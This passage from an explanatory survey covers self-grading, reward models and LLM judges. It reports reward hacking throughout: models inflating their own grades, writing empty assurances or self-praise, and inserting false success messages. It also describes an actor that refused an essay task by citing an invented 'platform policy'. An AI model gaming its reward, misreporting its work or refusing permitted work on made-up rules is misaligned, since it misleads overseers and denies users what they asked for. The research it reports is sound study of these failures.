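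Models often rate their own work too highly even when they have nothing to gain. The Honest condition measures this overconfidence, and any extra inflation in Selfgrade comes from the conflict of interest.

Africa and Ting define inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so the conflict of interest accounts for about 0.37. Part of that difference comes from worse summaries, and part from higher grades. Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in Control. On film reviews, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. In Honest it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, so there was little overconfidence on these clearer tasks without the conflict of interest.

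The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the model's overconfidence. A good summary can share few words with the reference, so a grade well above its ROUGE score is not necessarily too high. The difference between Honest and Selfgrade is more reliable because both use the same scale.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work is less certain to be rewarded there. This fits the lemma, in which the advantage of inflating is at least 0.8 if honest work earns a reward of 0.2, but may be as little as 0.1 if honest work earns 0.9. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, which Africa and Ting take as a sign that capable models may pursue the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But in Selfgrade the reward depended only on the grade. A simpler explanation is that nothing in training pushed Mistral to lose a skill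 it already had.

The experiment covers two models and three short tasks, and a model can manipulate its grade only by writing a high number. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or inflate them more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn of a possibility the experiment does not test: a model might learn that its grades affect human trust or deployment decisions, and could then inflate them even when they have no effect on its reward.

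### Self-rewarding language models

Self-grading methods meant for practical use usually reinforce the model's answer but not the grade it writes, so the model can't increase its reward simply by learning to write "5 out of 5".

An early example comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. They then repeated the following steps:

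1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does so three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The researchers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discard ties.
5. Training makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser, and the resulting model starts the next round.

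Raising every grade by a point would not affect training, because only the order of the grades matters. If the model gave every answer full marks, there would be no pairs left to train on.

Two rounds of training on its own grades raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. Most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, when training on human-ranked grading examples raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

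Over the same rounds, the average length of the model's answers more than doubled. Judges tend to score longer answers higher, so some of the measured gain may come from length. Length doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers also preferred the later versions in blind comparisons. But accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.27% to 57.70%. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off and left open whether more rounds would lead to reward hacking.

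A successor called Meta-Rewarding tries to keep the judge improving along with the actor. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if only the actor improves, the judge's feedback becomes less and less useful, and the actor begins to exploit it. Meta-Rewarding therefore adds a third role, in which the model grades its own grading, and trains the model at both answering and judging. It also corrects for the preference for long answers. The judge can then improve, but an error common to all three roles can still pass every check.

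Reward hacking has since appeared in creative writing, where no answer key exists. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories. One story has a string of symbols in the middle of an otherwise normal sentence. A measure of repeated phrases also rose from 11.51 to 13.58 with one such method. A variant that compared stories in pairs and introduced the grading criteria in stages lowered it to 7.52.

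### Rewarding agreement

When a problem has a definite answer, a model can also supply its own reward without writing a grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

Training a model on its own grades can raise its accuracy without any outside information. Suppose that on 70 of 100 problems a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes the most common answer certain on every problem, accuracy rises to 70%, because the model always gets the 70 problems right, though it can no longer get any of the other 30 right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025)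 proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's leading answer towards 1 whether or not that answer is right.

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on true answers. With the hardest set, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

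He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed the same rise and fall in every method they tested that rewards a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself. The collapse came sooner with some methods than with others, but none prevented it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that such methods had less success even early in training. In their main comparison, majority voting produced lasting gains only in models with extra mathematical training, and rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

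A model that collapses on mathematics doesn't always get worse at other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after such a collapse. Those trained on confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those trained on majority votes stayed about the same, possibly because they had learned a trick that affected only the final answer and left their reasoning mostly intact.

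Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by collecting the original model's majority answers once and keeping them fixed. Training stayed stable because the model could no longer change its own target, and results were about as good as before. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. Neither change corrects a wrong majority answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly notes that a range of safeguards for majority voting reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

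### Asking the model whether it is right

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask the model a more direct question about its own solution to a problem: "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Yes". Training reinforces only the solution, so the model isn't directly rewarded for becoming more inclined to say yes.

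Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on school mathematics problems using its own grades. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as in a run that used the true answers. The results were similar whether the current model or a frozen copy from the start of training did the grading.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training well past this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer over and over or including empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they read. Accuracy also began to fall under two frozen judges from other model families, so the model didn't need to change its own judge to cause the decline.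 The most likely explanation is that ordinary search found persuasive wording.

A panel of judges did not solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model being trained and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again because the model found patterns that most of the panel accepted.

Showing the judge a small number of correct answers worked much better. For a random 10% of the training problems, the researchers gave the judge the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy then stayed stable through the extended training. When they did this for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly.

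The logarithm may help explain why so few answers are enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem. The reward goes up by about 0.04. If the judge recognizes that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is about 6.9 lower than for a correct answer. Even if this happens on only one problem in 100, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07 per problem, more than the assurance adds.

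The problems with true answers came from the same pool as the others, so the model couldn't tell which solutions the judge could check. In practice, problems with known answers are often easier. A model might learn to be accurate on those and persuasive on the rest, and the experiment doesn't show whether 1% would still be enough then.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a similar anchor. It trains a model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, and a language model judges the predictions. A model trained this way can learn to raise its score by inserting praise for its own predictions. Part of the reward therefore comes from fixed rules that praise can't influence, and the judge requires an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined.

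### Revising drafts without training

Self-grading can go wrong even when the model's weights never change. In *self-refinement*, one instance of a model writes a draft, a second scores and criticises it, and the first revises it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) ran five rounds of this on 23 college application essays, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human readers with humanities backgrounds scored the same essays by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts.

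GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, people saw little improvement after the first revision, and sometimes a decline. GPT-4 also scored its own revisions too high, but people thought its later drafts were improving.

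Pan and colleagues attribute the gap between the judge's scores and human scores to the history that author and judge share, which leads both to misread the criteria in the same way. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays in a fresh session, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so simple self-preference is not enough to explain the gap. A conflict of interest can't explain it either, because the judge was not rewarded for high scores. Letting both author and judge see three earlier rounds instead of one widened the gap. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with 23 essays the study could have missed a small one.

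### When a model's own grades help

Self-grading is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 can take many trial divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Researchers call this a *generation-verification gap*. When He and colleagues trained models to verify their own answers on tasks with such a gap, performance kept improving and did not collapse as it did when the reward was agreement or confidence. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

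Turner and Baker objected to relying on easy checking, arguing that a capable actor can design its output to defeat the checker. How much this matters depends on the check. An actor has almost no room to persuade a checker that only multiplies two numbers, but a great deal when the checker must decide whether an essay is moving. A judge that reads a mathematical argument to decide whether its conclusion is right falls in between, because the actor wrote the argument and could have written it to persuade.

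It also helps if the model already knows a good deal about the subject. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting worked for models whose reasoning steps supported their answers. Llama-3.2-3B initially gained nothing from it. The model made substantial gains from the same self-generated reward after the researchers trained it on about 52 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The gains were modest when they skipped the mathematical text, and the method did not work when the solutions left out the reasoning, even if the model had trained on the mathematical text first.

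Training briefly on a few problems is safer than training for a long time on many. Shafayat and colleagues applied majority voting directly to a test of 30 competition problems, and accuracy rose slightly and then stayed level. The model settled on one answer for each problem, which left little to reinforce. On larger sets, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they used, so they could find when to stop by holding back 1% of the training problems and checking the model against known answers. He and colleagues found that the number of steps before the collapse predicts how much a model will gain from training on true answers.

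A model's judgement can also cover qualities that an answer key misses. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems that came with the correct answer, then tested them with a random wrong answer in its place. Models trained to reach the right answer mostly argued for the wrong one they were given. A model rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the question solved over 80% of the problems. The researchers also trained a model to answer questions about a text, basing its reward on both exact matches with the correct answer and its own judgement of whether the text supported its answer. This model scored 70.4% on a separate test of sticking to a supplied text, compared with 61.8% for one trained on exact matches alone. But its accuracy on DROP, one of the eight question sets it had trained on, was 24.2%, against 50.7% for the other model.

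## Optimizing against a separately trained reward model

With a separately trained reward model, the actor cannot write its own scores, which is the easiest way to cheat in self-grading. The actor can still search for the reward model's errors, though, and quality can collapse as it did under self-evaluation.

### From human comparisons to a score

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They start with a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

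P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all comparisons.

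Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. The comparisons also cover only the kinds of answers people were shown. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes.

### Training the actor against the score

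Researchers call the actor the *policy* at this stage. When developers train it to raise its score, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) do in *SALMON*. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives this answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model would give it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the model now gives an answer ten times as often as it did at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with λ = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points.

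The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind the judge was trained on. But it applies to good and bad changes alike, so an answer that the judge overrates by a full point still scores higher overall after the 0.23 penalty.

### Measuring the gap with a gold model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

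They did this with *best-of-n sampling*, which works like the earlier plan-selection example but with answers in place of plans, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the actor's weights. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and its differences from human judgment are in addition to the gap between proxy and gold scores that the experiment measured.

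Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers set the starting model's average gold score to 0. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting model and the optimized one. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method, and the values depend on the reward model. Broadly, α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces them.

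The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score.) At twice the peak distance, the gain is back to zero. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 answers, and the gain disappears at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. It is hard to go far past the peak with best-of-n because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and without a penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so overshooting is much easier.

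Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

As in the plan-selection example, normally distributed noise in the scores would shrink the gains but not reverse them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

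Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger actor did not exploit the proxy more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The drift penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding may depend on their training settings.

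Later work has extended the curves but has not settled their exact form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

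### Judges that reason before scoring

Many newer judges are *generative* reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. The critique can be poor even when the verdict is right, because a judge that merely guesses between two answers will be right about half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct verdicts, even from leading models, came with flawed critiques. They compared the critiques with human ones, so some of those counted as flawed may have made a valid point that the human didn't mention.

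Actors exploit these judges too. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. When the reward included the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many tiny steps. When another rule penalised long solutions, they put the whole solution in one step.

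In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to imitate it. Some gave only a score, while others were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The 2022 pattern recurred with score-only judges of every size tested, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The actors came close to full marks from the judge that trained them, but their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a drift penalty didn't prevent it.

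With the reasoning judges, the gold scores also rose, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers of one actor, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing the tasks. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it said that "platform policy" did not allow it to write essays. It then added a marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The same strategy appeared throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected.

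Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this pattern didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers in pairs, the actor scored 89.6%, just behind the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second actor, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on them with similar tricks.

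A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2022. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses, so the actor could find answers that fooled both. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary test answers did little to predict this problem. Two judges built on the same 4-billion-parameter model, one trained on the gold judge's reasoning and one not, scored 85.9 and 85.1 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, but only actors trained with the first kind ended with high gold scores.

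The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar mismatch for generative reward models. Versions that reason first do better on validation tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once an actor trains against them.

### Praise mistaken for the work

An actor can also raise its score by telling the judge that the work is good. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, several biases and random noise. One bias is self-certification, the judge's tendency to accept an answer's claims about itself. Training can raise the score through that bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

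SALMON is a method for training an assistant with very few human labels. A language model picks the better of two answers according to written principles, and a reward model learns from these choices to apply whatever principles it is given. In early runs, Sun and colleagues noticed that the assistant often ended its answers by praising them. They gave the reward model a new principle that an AI should not comment on its own response, and they report that this worked well without new human comparisons.

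The researchers also tested the reward model on pairs of answers that people had ranked. When given principles about helpfulness, it agreed with people on 72.1% of pairs. After the researchers added a passage beginning "This response perfectly engages with the instruction", agreement fell to 17.3%. They do not specify which answer received the passage, but a result so far below chance suggests it was the worse one. When the model was given the principle against self-comment, agreement on the altered pairs rose to 89.8%. That probably overstates how well the model judges quality, because the praise itself had become a clue to which answer was worse. With the same principle, agreement on the unaltered pairs was only 69.8%.

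The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which predicts a computer's output and learned to praise its own predictions, is a harder case. It inserted assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. A ban on self-praise would not work, because real programs print success messages. The judge needs information about what the program would actually have printed. The fixed checks described earlier serve that purpose, but they make up only a tenth of the reward. The Qwen team also passed only the marked prediction to the judge, so that praise in the simulator's reasoning could not affect the score. The team uses the simulator to train other agents, and an agent trained on false success messages could learn to rely on commands that fail on a real computer.

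Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite both cases as examples of the risk of relying on favourable descriptions. They add that the effect depends on the judge. In one set of tests, a fixed persuasive message with nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, although more structured attacks did better.

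### Ensembles

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty, since an answer's score is less reliable when the models score it differently. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the common defences against over-optimization.

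How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates one bad answer in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate only one bad answer in 100,000, but if they all learned the same error from the same comparisons, all five will overrate one in ten. Real ensembles fall between these cases, and training pushes the actor towards the errors that the members share. Rentschler and Roberts tried a four-judge panel, and accuracy still eventually collapsed.

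### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect comparisons of the actor's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. This corrects errors that the actor has already found. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69βd. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten rounds, each stopped at its peak, would improve the gold score ten times as much as one. The paper expects the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. Even where it holds, the gold score falls if any round goes on too long.

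Retraining is also expensive. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic found that it had to update its reward model weekly, and Meta collected new preferences every week for Llama 2. Training the 70-billion-parameter chat version took about 1.4 million human comparisons.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* replaces one overall score with a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of points earned. This makes the judge's decisions easier to inspect, but the gold score can still rise and then fall during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score from an independent, more expensive judge did this while the training score kept improving. On one set of research questions, the independent score dropped 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in the training judge could not explain this, because it would shift that judge's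 scores without making the independent score fall.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. During training, they measured how often the whole panel rejected criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

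The weak judge and its rubrics stayed the same during this time, but training kept answers whose faults the judge missed, so a growing share of its new approvals were wrong. An actor can therefore shape the verdicts of a judge it cannot alter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimization will produce, as well as on existing labels. Tests on answers collected before training can't establish that it is reliable on those new answers.

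The two judges also failed in similar ways, for example by accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or by treating something an answer only implied as if it were stated. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. That is discouraging for ensembles of judges, though both of these judges come from OpenAI, and judges from different developers might fail in less similar ways.

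A rubric can also be incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance contributed to the decline, but did not test this by changing the weights.

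Researchers are trying several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* omits a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the actor cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot penalise an error that the full list doesn't cover. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the actor's mistakes, and *RubricArmor* corrects defects in the rubric before training begins. Both can add missing criteria if the revision process detects the problem.

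## Whether language-model judges favour their own answers

When a developer uses a leading language model to rank a group of models that includes it, the judge's mistakes may favour its own answers. In the main experiments on this question, the judge gains nothing from its verdict, so any bias they find is ordinary error and not a conflict of interest. The bias can still distort a leaderboard, and it affects the reward if a developer trains a model on the grades it gives its own answers.

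### What a win rate leaves out

*Self-preference* is the amount by which a judge overrates its own answers, over and above the amount by which it overrates other models' answers. If *s* is the judge's score for an answer and *q* is the answer's true quality on the same scale, then

self-preference = (average of *s* − *q* for its own answers) − (average of *s* − *q* for other models' answers)

The second average removes general leniency, so a judge that adds a point to every answer's score has a self-preference of zero. An answer counts as the judge's "own" if the same model wrote it, whether or not that model has a notion of itself.

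A win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, does not account for the quality of the answers. A model that writes better answers should pick them more often. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If independent readers prefer the judge's answers on 60 questions, the judge overrates itself by 10 percentage points. If they prefer them on 75, it underrates itself by 5 points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference on open-ended tasks in this way, using the majority vote of three uninvolved models in place of readers.

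Subtracting the readers' preference rate from the judge's can still mislead. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer on average 50 times in 100. If readers prefer its answers on only 40 of those questions, the subtraction gives 10 points of bias where there is none. Random error pulls every win rate towards 50%, so this method overstates bias in weak models and understates it in strong ones.

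Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by comparing how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer another model's. They used conversations in which users had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, was the largest among eight judges, three of which had negative scores. Choosing at random would score zero, since it would agree with users half the time in both cases.

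The same counts also give a much smaller figure. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of 2,238 comparisons, and users picked it in 1,960, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. Both figures are correct. GPT-4 picked its own answer in most of the comparisons where users preferred the other one, but there were only 278 of these, and it also rejected 108 of its own answers that users preferred. Many of the 278 may have been close, and so hard for any judge. Much of the later dispute is about how to treat such cases.

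### Three possible causes

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers could detect self-preference without human ratings because, when two models judged the same pairs, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries added up to more than 1. Each model therefore rated its own summaries higher, on average, than the other model did.

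Panickssery and colleagues next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that self-recognition causes self-preference. For instance, the training may have taught the models to pick their own text whenever they saw two options, regardless of the question.

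Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a similar link when judges decided whether computer programs passed tests. When judges identified a program as their own, they wrongly marked its failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often as they did for unrelated models' programs. When they did not identify their own program, the ratio was 0.72. This is also a correlation, and a judge may be more likely to claim a program because it already looks correct to it.

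A second explanation is that judges like familiar text, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*, which describes how surprising a model finds a text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

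Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity, which is lower for text more familiar to the judge. Most of the judges they could test chose the more familiar answer more often than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges also treated their own answers much like other answers, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured familiar text more strongly than people did but underrated its own answers, so familiarity does not always produce self-preference.

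Pombal and colleagues compared answers with similar perplexity, meaning that they were about equally familiar to the judge. Even among the most familiar quarter of programs, judges wrongly passed their own failing programs 1.48 times as often as those written by others. The corresponding ratio for medical answers was only 1.03. Familiarity may therefore explain most of the bias on medical answers but leave much of it unexplained on programs.

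The third possibility is that the judge repeats its own mistake. A model that miscalculates 17 × 24 as 398 will write 398 as its answer, and if it makes the same mistake while judging, it will mark 398 as correct. It would do the same if another model had written 398. But when the judge prefers its own 398 to another model's correct answer, 408, the mistake looks like favouritism. To measure how often judges mark their own wrong answers as correct, researchers need tasks with answers they can check.

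### Justified and harmful preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. The paper concentrated on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, where a judge's vote for its own answer is either justified or harmful.

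The best models' votes for their own answers were usually justified. On mathematics, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were justified, as were about 95% of the strongest Llama model's. On the other two tasks, the figures for these two models ranged from 81% to 89%. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still voted for itself in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models generally cast such harmful votes at a higher rate, most clearly on mathematics and factual questions.

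These results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge correctly answers 95 of 100 such questions. If it votes for its own answer on 93 of those 95, and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong, then 96% of its votes for itself are justified, but it also votes for itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong. This may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants a reliable leaderboard, but not to someone who relies on the model to catch its own rare mistakes.

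The harmful votes in Chen and colleagues' study fit the third cause, since a judge that could not solve a problem may not be able to tell which solution is right. These votes don't show that the judge would treat another model's error differently.

### Bias or incompetence on hard questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favour answers because they are their own. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a reference model had answered correctly, and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own wrong answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again. The difference between the two probabilities shows how much the judge's vote depends on the answer being its own. A judge that guesses has a 50% probability of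 choosing either wrong answer, so its difference is zero.

Measured against this baseline, Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% rate of harmful votes on mathematics was an excess of 20.0 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's 30.6% rate was an excess of −5.1 points, so it was slightly less likely to vote for its own errors than for other models' errors. Roytburg and colleagues also applied the baseline to data from four earlier studies, covering 37,448 queries. About half of the original findings stayed statistically significant. Measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6%, which is why they say the correction could remove that share of measurement error.

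The reduction varies between judges, so that average does not mean each one has only a tenth of the bias previously reported. The reduction was 63% for Qwen2.5-72B, which keeps a sizeable bias, and 117% for Llama-3.2-3B, whose result changed sign. Those two figures average about 90%. The reduction also looks large because the original figure counts every vote a judge casts for its own wrong answer, and a judge choosing by coin flip would already score 50% on that measure.

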